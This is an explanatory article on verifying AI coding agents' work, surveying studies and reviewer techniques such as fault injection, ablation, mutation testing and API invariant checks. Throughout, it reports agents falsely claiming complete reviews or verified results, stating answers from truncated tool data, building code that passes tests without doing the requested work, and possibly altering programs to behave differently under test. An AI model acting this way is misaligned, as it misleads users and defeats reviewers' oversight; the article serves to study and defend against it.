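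In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though the researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared only there. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 53% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. The proportion of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

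The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted they had not opened every file missed 77%, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade subagents, extra agents that take over part of the work. With subagents, more runs covered every file, but the agents were no more honest in reporting incomplete reviews.

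The tasks were long reviews designed to test thoroughness, and the researchers developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The rates may be much lower for short edits.

In Advani's tests with simulated apps, agents that falsely reported success tended to read the same kind of data repeatedly, such as a list of past payments, without changing anything. This pattern was most common on the easiest tasks.

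### When the check itself hid the fault

One of the agents in Yang and colleagues' study was repairing a plugin that hung when the coding tool OpenCode started. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. In the test, the plugin started in 19 milliseconds, so the agent told the user that it should start normally. The user tried it, and it still hung. The agent had run the test and reported the result correctly, but the mock had replaced the services the plugin needed. The first of Voas and Miller's conditions probably failed here, because the test never ran the plugin's interaction with OpenCode.

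Another agent pushed a repair to a live service and reported it as "deployed and healthy". The health check had succeeded, but for the old version, which was still running. The new build hadn't started. A third agent ran a code checker and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", which hid any warnings. The one remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

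Yang and colleagues classed 56 of the 339 challenged claims (17%) with the plugin case, because the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. They classed another 12 (4%) with the health check case, because the agent credited work or a result to the wrong version. The method counts only problems that users noticed, so it undercounts faults that stay hidden. For example, a user who doesn't restart OpenCode straight away can't challenge the agent's claim.

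An agent can also choose an oracle that hides the fault. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in several harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks with tests that the agent can't see. They looked closely at the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness, which failed 45 of 63 tasks. It wrote a final report on 35 of the failed tasks, and in all 35 it said it had verified every requirement.

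One of these tasks was to design a chip for a simple game console whose video output had to match a reference image exactly. The agent had no reference image, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the chip's output with the model's. It fixed several real defects, and the mismatch fell by more than 99%. Then it removed the rest by comparing frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of the model's. It reported a pixel-perfect result, but the hidden test found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

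The harness prompted the agent to check every requirement again before finishing. The agent repeated the same comparison over seven more turns and reached the same conclusion. Across the benchmark, the harness issued this prompt in 54 of 63 tasks, and the prompt did not decide the result in any of the cases Li and colleagues examined closely. The same model in another harness repaired the last defect in the console and passed, so it was capable of completing the task.

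Li and colleagues argue that more checking can't make up for a missing acceptance test. The user can supply one, but a Microsoft study found that agents sometimes build just to pass the test. The close review by Li and colleagues covered one model in one harness, with one run of each task, so other combinations of model and harness may do better.

### Tools that return part of the data

An agent learns most of what it knows about a system through its tools. If a tool returns incomplete data and reports success, the agent is in much the same position as the shop's customers.

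Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested agents by making their tools fail on purpose. Four models worked through 30 tasks, such as adding up the revenue in a database, using real files and a real database. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault, including refused permissions, timeouts and truncated data, and compared each final answer with the correct one. The agents answered correctly in 46% of 2,100 runs, admitted failure or gave no result in 37%, and stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact in the remaining 17%.

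The rate of false answers depended heavily on what the tool returned:

| Fault | Correct | False answer | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data, returned as a success | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

One agent received half the rows of a table and no error message. It added up those rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabricated, which is harsh, because the agent correctly added the data it had.

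To check that the data caused the difference, the researchers ran another experiment where the fault always occurred at the same point and only the tool's reply varied. Agents gave false answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16% when it returned an explicit refusal. For DeepSeek-V4, the figures were 25% and zero. For the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, they were 37% and 33%, so an explicit refusal does not stop every model from giving false answers.

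In 91% of runs where a call returned partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the call at most once. The fault was permanent, so repeating the call would not have helped, but comparing the number of rows returned with the size of the table might have. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning explicitly before each action, the rate of false answers on truncated data rose from 38% to 52%.

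Two other remedies worked for most faults but did little for truncated data. An instruction never to invent values reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but the rate on truncated data stayed at about 40%. A second, stronger model that monitored the agent reduced the overall rate to 10.8%, but the rate on truncated data fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor started after an error appeared, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data.

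### When the agent saw the fault

In three of the 35 final reports that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had noticed a discrepancy during its own checks and explained it away as a defect in its test program, a problem it thought it had already repaired, or behaviour that existed before its edit. In all three cases, the hidden tests failed on that same point.

Three out of 35 is a small share, and these agents seem to have been mistaken rather than deceptive. In the other 32 cases, Li and colleagues found no sign that the agent had noticed a problem, and the reports were just as confident. A reader would have needed the transcripts to tell the two groups apart.

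In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of transcripts, with 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones. People annotated the runs, starting from a model's draft. The runs came from seven models in three harnesses, mostly from 2025. In a typical failed run, the agent made the decisive mistake at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one run, a command that should have moved the agent into a project's folder printed nothing and left it where it was. The agent assumed the command had worked, built an entire website in the wrong place, and got its first error message 21 steps after the mistake.

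Signs of trouble appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. Among the runs with such signs, agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. This difference doesn't prove that responding leads to success, since easier problems may produce clearer errors, but it does show that agents often have useful evidence and don't act on it. Models can also ignore explicit warnings.

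In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success with false evidence. This usually began after the run had become unrecoverable, so it seldom caused the failure. An agent can therefore overlook a fault at first and conceal it later in the same run.

Smyth and colleagues' results are more favourable to agents. Agents reported a planted defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, but only 2% of the time when they hadn't. In the 17% of cases where they had read the lines but reported nothing, they probably sometimes failed to recognise the defect. In these reviews, incomplete reading was a much bigger problem than withholding known defects.

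### Agents usually report failures they are told about

The most favourable results come from Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only by calling a tool, such as what the balance of a fictional account was. The system forced the model to call the tool, which never returned a usable answer. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's reply didn't support, or gave a false reason for not answering.

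When the tool reported an error, none of the 172 responses was dishonest. When it reported success but withheld the value, the rate of dishonest responses ranged from 3.5% to 45.3%. The rate was highest when the tool returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. That rate may overstate the danger, because the researchers also counted answers that simply repeated such a placeholder, which few users would mistake for a real value.

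Truncated replies had the lowest rate in Sethi and colleagues' experiment, 3.5%, but the highest in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment. The results probably differ because Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, so the model could detect that the answer was missing, whereas a table with half its rows looks complete.

The two studies also had different results for explicit errors. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, these errors still led to false answers in roughly one run in seven. Their tasks had several steps and other possible data sources, which gave the agents more opportunities to go wrong, and two of the four models they tested were older Llama models.

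Even so, both studies and the earlier experiment with two small Qwen models suggest that an agent needs a clear report of the failure. If the shop's function raised an error instead of returning 1.20, a capable agent would probably report the error.

Sethi and colleagues found a simple remedy for cases where the tools can't be changed. They told the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" for empty, unreadable or redacted data. The rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to check the data, without requiring the status line, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails. The remedy depends on the model recognising that the data is unusable, so it might not help with bad data that looks usable,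 such as half a table or an exchange rate of 1.20.

### Which studies can tell the causes apart

To find out why a report was wrong, researchers need to know what the agent could see as well as what it claimed.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they can tell about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Advani | The agent's claim and the final state of the system | Little, except that some agents changed nothing before claiming success |
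| Smyth and colleagues | Files claimed and files opened | Isolates agents that did not look, because nothing hid the files |
| Kaynar and colleagues | The same tasks with visible and hidden faults | Separates hidden faults from those the agent could see |
| Sethi and colleagues | Similar questions with visible and hidden failures | The same, and the forced call rules out agents that did not look |
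| Yang and colleagues | Individual claims and the agent's record | Can identify the cause in single cases, but gives no totals by cause |
| Li and colleagues | Transcripts, final reports and hidden tests | Separates discrepancies the agent saw from those it missed, for one model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Whole transcripts | Separates unchecked assumptions, misread output and ignored signs, but for the decisive mistake rather than the final report |

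None of the seven groups hid a fault behind a working cache or fallback in the agent's own code and counted how often the agent's self-check found it. Kaynar and colleagues came closest, with the truncated data in their experiment. The studies are good evidence that agents often accept a plausible result, but we still don't know how often agents miss masked faults in software.

### Using a report

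A second model can compare an agent's report with the agent's record. Yang and colleagues built such a detector with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and about 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. Advani had much less success using older models to judge whether a whole task was complete. Those models did little better than chance because they tended to judge a task complete when the closing message was confident. A simple program that used word patterns did considerably better.

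The newer detector may be able to catch an agent that never opened a file or that ignored a warning. It is unlikely to find a broken live call hidden by a full cache, because the record and the report are both accurate. To find that fault, the reviewer needs to know whether the cache or the live call produced the result.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent's report should state the version it tested, the conditions of the test and what remains unchecked, but they haven't tested whether such reports lead to better decisions. In the plugin case, the agent could have written that the plugin started with a mock client in 19 milliseconds and that nobody had yet tried it in OpenCode. In the shop, the agent would write that the page showed $108, that the rate came from the cache, and that it had not tested the live call.

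## Switching off one path at a time

The most direct way to test the web shop's live call is to switch off every other possible source of an exchange rate and reload the page. The reviewer can then switch those sources back on and break the live call on purpose, to see whether each alternative works and whether any check or alarm reports the break.

### Four settings in the web shop

The shop has two alternative paths, the cache and the hard-coded rate of 1.20, so there are four settings to try. The table shows the price of a 100-euro item in each setting, with the agent's broken live call and with a working one. The true rate is still 1.08, and the cache holds a fresh rate.

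| Cache | Hard-coded rate | Page if the live call is broken | Page if the live call works |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $108 | $108 |
| on | off | $108 | $108 |
| off | on | $120 | $108 |
| off | off | error | $108 |

The agent checked its work with both alternatives on. Switching off only the hard-coded rate makes no difference, because the program gets a rate from the cache first. With only the cache off, the page shows $120, and a reviewer who knows the day's rate will be suspicious. But if the hard-coded rate happened to be 1.08, the page would still show $108. A broken live call is certain to produce an error only when both alternatives are off.

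The shop needs a way to switch each path off. Here is its original exchange-rate function with one added:

```python
OFF = os.environ.get("PATHS_OFF", "").split(",")

def usd_rate():
    try:
        rate = None if "cache" in OFF else cache.get("EUR-USD")
        if rate is None:
            if "live" in OFF:
                raise RateServiceError("switched off for a test")
            rate = fetch_live_rate()
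            if "cache" not in OFF:
                cache.set("EUR-USD", rate, hours=24)
        return rate
    except Exception:
        if "constant" in OFF:
            raise
        return 1.20
```

Setting `PATHS_OFF` to `cache,constant` switches off both alternatives. For a single check, it is simpler to delete the cached rate and replace `return 1.20` with `raise` in a throwaway copy of the program.

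The switch may not take effect. This program reads `PATHS_OFF` only when it starts, so if the reviewer forgets to restart it, the page will show $108 from the cache and the reviewer will wrongly conclude that the live call works. To rule this out, the reviewer can point the live call at a small test server that always returns a rate of 2.00. If the page then shows $200, the price must have come through the live call. The reviewer still needs a run with the real service, because the test server won't reveal a wrong address or password.

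### Breaking the live call on purpose

To find an alternative that the agent has broken, the reviewer leaves on one path at a time.

| Only path left on | Correct result | What an error would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Live call | $108 | The page can't get a rate from the service |
| Cache, filled beforehand | $108 | The page can't use a stored rate |
| Hard-coded rate | $120 | The rough price isn't available, perhaps because the agent misspelt the constant's name |

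In the last run, $120 is the correct result because the programmer chose 1.20 as a rough emergency rate. A misspelt constant would show up immediately in this run.

Knowing that an alternative exists isn't enough, because a system may fail to use it. In *Redundancy Does Not Imply Fault Tolerance*, Ganesan, Alagappan and colleagues (2017) tested eight storage systems that keep copies of the same data on several machines. In each run they introduced a single fault into one block of one file on one machine and left the copies on the other machines intact. All eight systems missed chances to recover the data from the intact copies. Often the affected machine crashed. Three systems could return corrupted data to users without warning, and four could lose data.

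Redis, a widely used data store, did not check one of its files for corruption, so the leading machine returned damaged data to users and copied it to the other machines. In Kafka, which stores messages in order, the researchers damaged the second of three messages on one machine. Kafka treated the damage as the result of a crash during writing and deleted the second and third messages. That machine could then become the leader and make the others delete their good copies too.

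The versions tested are about a decade old, and the researchers planted the faults, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It does show that how a tester breaks a path matters. These systems could generally survive losing a whole machine, so a test that switched one off might well have passed.

Alvaro and Tymon point out in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* that when a service fails, a program that calls it can get only an error, a corrupted answer, or a delay that may never end. The switch in the shop's code produces only an error. If the rate service hung and the call had no time limit, the page would hang too and never use the hard-coded rate. If the service returned 10.8 instead of 1.08, the page would show $1,080 and the cache would keep the wrong rate for a day.

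Alvaro and Tymon suspect that delays alone would expose most bugs in the code that handles failures, since programmers can test the other two cases with ordinary unit tests. For an agent's edit, it is probably better to start with an error, because a misspelt name or a missing import produces one.

Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the rest of its system coped. In a later real incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives this as an example of what Netflix's testing tool missed, because the tool could imitate only one type of error at each point.

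### How many runs it takes

With *n* alternatives, there are 2ⁿ ways to switch them on and off, or 1,024 for ten alternatives. Testing the primary path and each alternative alone takes *n* + 1 runs, or 11 for ten alternatives. This works because a path that is switched off can't hide a fault in the one that is on. The reviewer then needs one more run with the live call broken and everything else on, as in a real outage, to see whether anything reports the break.

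Testing each path alone misses faults that appear only when paths interact. Suppose an agent changes the shop's program so that it caches every rate it uses, including the hard-coded one. Each path still works alone. But if the rate service goes down for a minute while the cache is empty, the program caches the hard-coded 1.20 and charges the wrong price for the next 24 hours.

At Netflix, Basiri and colleagues delayed a call by about 900 milliseconds to imitate a slow service, and found an interaction between the call's timeout and the number of threads (workers) reserved for it. The timeout was much longer than the service normally took to respond, so all the reserved threads were soon waiting. The program then served the fallback for a while without trying the call at all. The fallback worked, and the solution was to shorten the timeout.

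Testing ten alternatives in pairs would take 45 more runs, which is often practical. The existing tools that *FastFI* (2026) uses for comparison also start with single faults and then try larger combinations. Different parts of a program may handle the same service's failure differently, so *FastFI* warns against one tool's assumption that a program that copes with the failure in one place will cope with it everywhere. If the shop's product page and its checkout have separate error handlers, the reviewer has to test both.

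Alvaro and Tymon describe lineage-driven fault injection, a way to choose which combinations of faults to inject. A tool records how the system produced a good result, works out which faults would block every known way of producing it, and injects them. If the system still produces the result, it must have used another path, which the tool adds to its list of known paths.

A reviewer can do the same by hand if the shop records where each rate came from. The rate comes from the cache at first, and should come from the live call once the cache is off. If the record shows the hard-coded rate instead, the reviewer has found the agent's fault on the second run. If the live call works, the reviewer switches it off too, and continues until no price appears. This takes at most four runs, and the reviewer doesn't have to know in advance which alternatives exist.

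Netflix's version of the tool had found 11 critical bugs when Alvaro and Tymon wrote. According to *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019), the method can expose bugs that need several faults at once, unlike choosing faults at random. The method's main weakness is that it assumes the same faults always give the same result. In the shop, this assumption could fail if another visitor's request refilled the cache between two runs.

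### A library that the tests did not use

Switching code off can also show whether a set of tests depends on it. In a no-op ablation, someone replaces a piece of code with code that does nothing ("no-op" is short for "no operation") and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they don't depend on the original code working.

Three Microsoft researchers used this method on the work of coding agents in *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026). They gave two agents the same task nine times each. Both agents used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with the model Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. The task was to rebuild an interactive data table written in React, a toolkit for web pages, in a rival toolkit called Angular. The instructions asked for a library of parts that other programmers could build into their own pages.

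A library can only be tested in a browser as part of a page, so the 222 tests ran on a demo, a small application that was supposed to use the library. Each agent did three runs in each of three conditions. In one, it had no access to the tests. In another, it could run them but saw only their names and results, and the instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it had the same access, but the instructions left out this warning and some other guidance.

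Ma and colleagues then audited four parts of each library: selecting rows, sorting them, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. For the runs with access to the tests, a script searched the demo for calls to the library. A part failed the audit if the library had no working code for it, or if the demo used its own copy of the code instead of the library's.

| Access to the tests | Scores with Claude | Scores with GPT-5.5 | Parts that failed the audit |
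|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 24 |
| Yes, as a development aid | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 6 of 24 |
| Yes, with looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 14 of 24 |

When agents had access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The agent in the other run never ran the tests and scored 161. But in seven of the 12 runs, the demo did some of the work that the library should have done. The demo's code was an alternative path that produced what the tests checked for, while the library's code never ran. In its closing message, one agent listed sorting, selection and resizing among the things it had built, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library.

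The ablation confirmed the audit. Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns in two runs that had each scored 222 out of 222. In the GPT-5.5 run, the demo had its own version of that code, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In the Claude run, the demo used the library's code, and 12 of the 29 tests failed.

Altogether they disabled 15 pieces of code. The audit had found 12 of them unused, and disabling those changed no test results. The other three were controls that the demo did use, and disabling them made 12, 15 and 7 tests fail. The controls matter because tests can also keep passing if the change never took effect, for example because the tests ran an old build.

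In the Claude run, 17 of the 29 resizing tests passed even though the columns could no longer change width. A reviewer should therefore look for any failure after an ablation, and not take a high pass rate as a sign that the code doesn't matter.

The study covers only one task and two agents that share a command-line tool, with three runs for each combination. Ma and colleagues say it shows that the behaviour exists but leaves its frequency an open question. The instructions in the two conditions with access to the tests differed in several ways, so the rise from 6 to 14 has no single clear cause. The zero in the first row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those agents delivered no demo in which to put a second copy of the code. The researchers connected each library to a demo by hand.

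The ablation also shows only that the tests gave no information about the unused code, not that the code was faulty. In the shop, if a reviewer replaces the body of `fetch_live_rate` with one that returns nothing and every test passes, the tests are inadequate, but the live call may work. The reviewer has to switch off both alternatives to find out whether it does.

### Emptying functions and planting small faults

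Researchers were emptying code to test the tests before coding agents existed. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) emptied functions one at a time in 21 open-source Java projects and ran each project's tests. Of the 28,808 functions they examined, all of which the tests ran, they could empty 2,540 (9%) without making any test fail. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects.

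One of these functions was supposed to send the same data to two places. Its test checked that the two copies matched. When the researchers emptied the function, it sent nothing to either place, and the test passed because two empty copies also match.

If a function returns a value, the replacement has to return something too. For whole numbers, Vera-Pérez and colleagues tried both 0 and 1, because a single value might happen to be right. In a program with fallbacks, an empty result may trigger one that keeps the tests passing, so the ablation is worth repeating with the fallbacks off.

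Developers from three of the projects looked at 101 of these functions and thought only 30 were worth better tests. A reviewer can save time by emptying only the functions the agent changed and those on the primary path.

Mutation testing makes smaller changes. A tool creates many copies of a program, each with one small fault, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and counts how many of these "mutants" make a test fail. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) compares this method with emptying whole functions. Emptying functions needs far fewer runs, because a program has fewer functions than instructions, but it misses weaknesses that small faults would reveal.

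Mutation testing can expose tests that an agent has weakened. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examined tests that use mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of a program. Agents sometimes got these tests to pass by loosening or omitting conditions, such as how many times the program may call a function. In one example, the agent's test and a reference test both caught a repeated call, but only the reference test caught a call that the program should never have made.

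Mutation testing results are still only a rough guide. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), tests that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults. But Hamidi (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied more than 6,000 faulty programs written by language models and found mutation testing only slightly better than measuring which lines and branches the tests run. Most of the faults were easy to catch, and the difficult ones were hard to trigger with either method. For finding a masked fault, a few runs with the alternative paths switched off are likely to be more useful than thousands of mutants.

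### Sabotaging the checks

A sabotage test applies the same idea to a single check. Someone introduces the fault the check is meant to catch, sees whether the check reports it, and then removes the fault. In the shop, the reviewer would break the live call and see whether the alarm goes off.

Wu's system requires every new check to pass a sabotage test, which is how the developers found the 67 empty checks. The program that ran the checks read each one's code from one field in a configuration file. For 67 of them, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program found nothing and ran empty code. This raised no error, so the checks passed every day for months. The developers discovered the problem when they sabotaged a newly written check and it still passed.

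The daily results could not have revealed this, because a check with no code passes, just as a check on a healthy system does. Other checks in Wu's system searched the program for a certain phrase and found it in their own text. The summary also counted only checks marked "fail", so when a check crashed and was marked "error", the summary still showed that everything was in order.

The developers also tried 16 kinds of damage on the system, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The checks caught all 16, but only after the developers added new checks in response to the exercise.

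Diagnostic tools need the same treatment. When macOS blocked Wu's backup job, it also blocked the developers' diagnostic tools, and the tools' empty output looked like a normal result. The developers have since changed the diagnosis software to save error messages separately and label refusals. A simple sabotage test would be to open a file on the backup drive and then run the tool that lists open files. If the list is empty, the tool can't access the drive.

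*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) reports similar faults in an agent's own tests. A Claude agent wrote a small operating system and the tools to build it, and Monperrus later used other agents to list every defect in the record of the work. Of the 113 defects in the system, 45 produced no error message. Another 12 were in the tests and test tools. One test never ran because nobody had given it an expected result. Some of the agent's improvised commands printed "IDENTICAL" after an earlier step had already failed.

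Other tests failed when nothing was wrong. One script timed out waiting for the system's startup message, which the emulator had discarded before the script connected.

Monperrus recommends running each test once on a system that is known to work, and treating a missing result as a failure. That run exposes tests that can't pass, but a new check also needs a sabotage test to show that it can fail. In the shop, the alarm should stay silent while the live call works and go off when somebody breaks that call. The project covers one session with one model, so its counts are weak evidence about other agents, but the advice takes almost no effort to follow.

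*ProFIPy* (2020) describes a tool that injects faults automatically and measures how often a program both fails and logs an error. Masked faults don't count in this figure because the program still produces its result. A reviewer could count them separately by breaking each path in turn and noting how often the output stays correct and the log still records the break.

The tool also saves time by first running the program without faults, then skipping any code that didn't run. This works poorly for fallbacks, which may not run in a healthy system.

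### Breaking parts of a live system

Testing a fallback can cause the outage that the fallback is meant to prevent. If a reviewer blocks the rate service on the live site and the hard-coded rate is broken, prices stop working for every customer.

Netflix runs such tests on real customers, a practice called chaos engineering. Basiri and colleagues give the example of testing the service that stores where each viewer stopped watching. People should still be able to start a video when this service fails. The platform makes requests to the service fail for a random 1% of users and picks another random 1% for comparison. It gives each group its own small set of servers and compares how many people in each group manage to start a video.

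Several precautions limit the damage:

- Tests run only on weekdays between 9 am and 5 pm, when engineers are at work.
- The platform stops a test early if it affects too many customers. Netflix's usual data is about five minutes old, so the platform has a faster source that updates every second.
- All tests together may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region.
- No tests run while Netflix is moving traffic away from a region in trouble.
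- The automatic tests skip services that have no fallback or whose failure is known to hurt customers.

These tests revealed time limits that were badly chosen and services that mattered more to the business than their owners had thought. Basiri and colleagues don't say how many problems they found.

The precautions also hide some faults. Amazon's website went down in about 2001 because every server used the fallback at once and overloaded the database. A test on 5% of the traffic might not have caused that overload. A fault that affects only one brand of television can also go unnoticed in the total for all brands.

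Many engineers prefer to avoid live tests. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the subject, reports that several authors advise using a separate test system, or testing on the live one only if the team can control the fault. For an agent's edit to a program like the shop, a test copy is nearly always enough to show whether the live call and the alternatives work, although the reviewer still has to check the live system's settings and passwords.

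### Making sure the safeguards are back on

After the test, the reviewer has to switch everything back on. If they forget the hard-coded rate, the shop has no protection the next time the rate service fails. Loading the page won't reveal the mistake, because with the cache on, the price is $108 either way. To check, the reviewer has to read the settings, or take a test copy with the same settings, empty its cache, break the live call and see whether the page shows $120.

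A test is safer if it automatically undoes its own changes. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), another review, lists a way to return to a known working state as a standard part of an experiment. Netflix attaches the fault to individual requests instead of changing the service. When the test ends, the platform stops marking requests and deletes the extra servers, so nobody has to remember to repair anything. A small team can get much the same protection by testing on a copy and deleting it afterwards. If the switches have to exist in the live program, each one should turn its path back on after a few minutes, and the program should log that a path is off.

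A tool that looks for faults should not also correct them. One of Wu's daily audits compared the list of scheduled jobs with the jobs actually set up, and changed the schedule when they differed. A bug made it create the same duplicate entry three times, and the developers then ruled that audits may only observe. A sabotage test has to change the system, but the check being tested should not be able to, because it might silently undo the damage before anyone can see whether it would have raised an alarm.

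### Keeping the switch away from the agent

An agent can run these tests on its own work and may find and repair a broken live call before anyone else looks. But its results shouldn't be the final evidence. Even without bad intentions, an agent that controls the switches can leave one in the wrong position, test only the easy settings, or change the program so that it behaves differently when `PATHS_OFF` is set. In the Microsoft study, agents with access to the tests often built what the tests checked instead of what the user had requested.

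An agent that writes its own tests can also write some that pass only when a fault is present. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted faults in three software projects and had language models write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In one example, the planted fault made a normal request fail, and the model wrote a test that required the failure. Anyone who later repaired the fault would see the test fail and might undo the repair.

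The reviewer should therefore run the final tests after the agent has finished, on a copy that the agent can't reach, with the original tests restored from the project's history. If the switches are part of the program, the reviewer should also read any changes the agent made to them. Blocking the rate service at the network is even safer, because the block doesn't depend on the agent's code.

Someone other than the agent should choose the faults as well, and a second model can help. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, showed a model small programs with their tests and asked it to write faults that the tests would miss. On two collections of programming exercises, 87.7% and 79.1% of its attempts passed all the tests shown but failed a more thorough set. Faults in a large system are harder to design, but a second model could still read the shop's tests and look for a way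 to break the live call without making any of them fail.

If the final run exposes a fault, the reviewer can give the agent the error message and let it try again. The agent needs to know that the page failed with both alternatives off, but it can repair the live call without access to the switches.

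## Checking the answer by an independent route

A reviewer can switch off the web shop's cache because the shop controls it. But agents' work often depends on outside services, such as a delivery company's tracking service, and nobody at the shop can switch off parts of those. The reviewer then has to test the answer itself by comparing it with something the same fault would not have changed.

Suppose the shop wants to know how many of its November parcels arrived late. The delivery company's API, which lets other programs send it requests, has a filter named `status`. The agent writes `state=late` instead of `status=late`. The service ignores the unrecognised filter and returns the total number of November parcels, 1,000, with a success code. The correct answer is 40. An error message would have exposed the agent's mistake at once, but the service returned a substitute result, much as a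 fallback does.

### How often services ignore a filter

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs, which provide data on subjects such as genes, chemicals and scientific papers. The paper tried two or three plausible but wrong filter names on each. Ten of the 15 returned the unfiltered count for at least one wrong name, with a success status and no warning. The largest error came from ChEMBL, a chemistry database, which reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct count. On iNaturalist, a site for wildlife sightings, the result was about 1.6 times the correct count, an error few people would notice.

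Three of the APIs also ignored a correctly named filter if its value contained a typo, such as an impossible date. Six of the 14 that the researchers could test returned fewer records than requested and gave no error. Altogether, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults. The researchers made the mistakes on purpose, so the figures measure how services respond to a bad request, not how often agents send one.

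### Checks that don't need the right answer

The reply "1,000" contains no sign that it is wrong, so Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, an addition to the harness that sends the same service a few extra requests and checks whether the answers are consistent. It tests invariants, which are properties that must hold in any correctly working system.

The main invariant is for counts. Every parcel is either late or not late, so the two groups must add up to the total:

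| Request | Filter works | Filter ignored |
|---|---|---|
| November parcels that are late | 40 | 1,000 |
| November parcels that are not late | 960 | 1,000 |
| Sum of the two | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| All November parcels | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the service ignores the filter, the sum is twice the total, so at least one answer must be wrong. The harness can detect this without knowing that the right answer is 40. The invariant also exposes other faults, such as a service that adds one to every count, where the two groups would sum to 1,002 but the total would be 1,001. When a request has several conditions, SilentGuard tests each in turn, because testing only the last would miss an ignored filter earlier in the list. This takes two extra requests per condition.

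Some services don't support a query for parcels that are "not late". For these, the harness can use the value-swap check, which repeats the request with a different filter value, such as `delivered` instead of `late`. If the answer is still 1,000, the service has probably ignored the filter. This check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names. It can raise a false alarm if two values have the same count, and it can miss an ignored filter if the total changes between the two requests.

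A third, simpler check is possible if the API publishes a list of its parameters. The harness can reject any request that uses a parameter name not on the list, which would stop `state=late` before it reached the service.

Checking the count invariant can also flag correct answers and miss wrong ones. If ten parcels have no status, a correct service may leave them out of both groups, and the sum is then 990 instead of 1,000. If the service counts every status that begins with "late", including "late-cancelled", it might report 55 late parcels and 945 others, which are both wrong but still add up to 1,000. Dip and colleagues also tested a service designed to give wrong answers that agree with each other, and the check caught at most 2.8% of those answers.

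SilentGuard was then tested on six new kinds of fault, invented after its design was finished. It reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining ones came from faults that left the invariant true. Anyone who installs such a check should test it with deliberate faults, such as a filter name that can't exist.

### When the wrong answer is zero

A service can also respond to a bad request with an empty result. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent altered requests to commercial APIs from 27 vendors. One of these services searches for people by job and employer. A request for people with the rank `vp` at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417. With `vice_president` instead of `vp`, it found none. When the researchers wrote the size range as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, they got 160,884, the same number as with no size filter.

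Comparing the results with and without the filter exposes the badly written range. It doesn't explain the zero, because a search that really has no matches also differs from the unfiltered one. The count invariant wouldn't help either, because the groups still add up if the service finds nobody listed as `vice_president` and counts everybody as something else. To find this mistake, the reviewer needs the list of values the service accepts.

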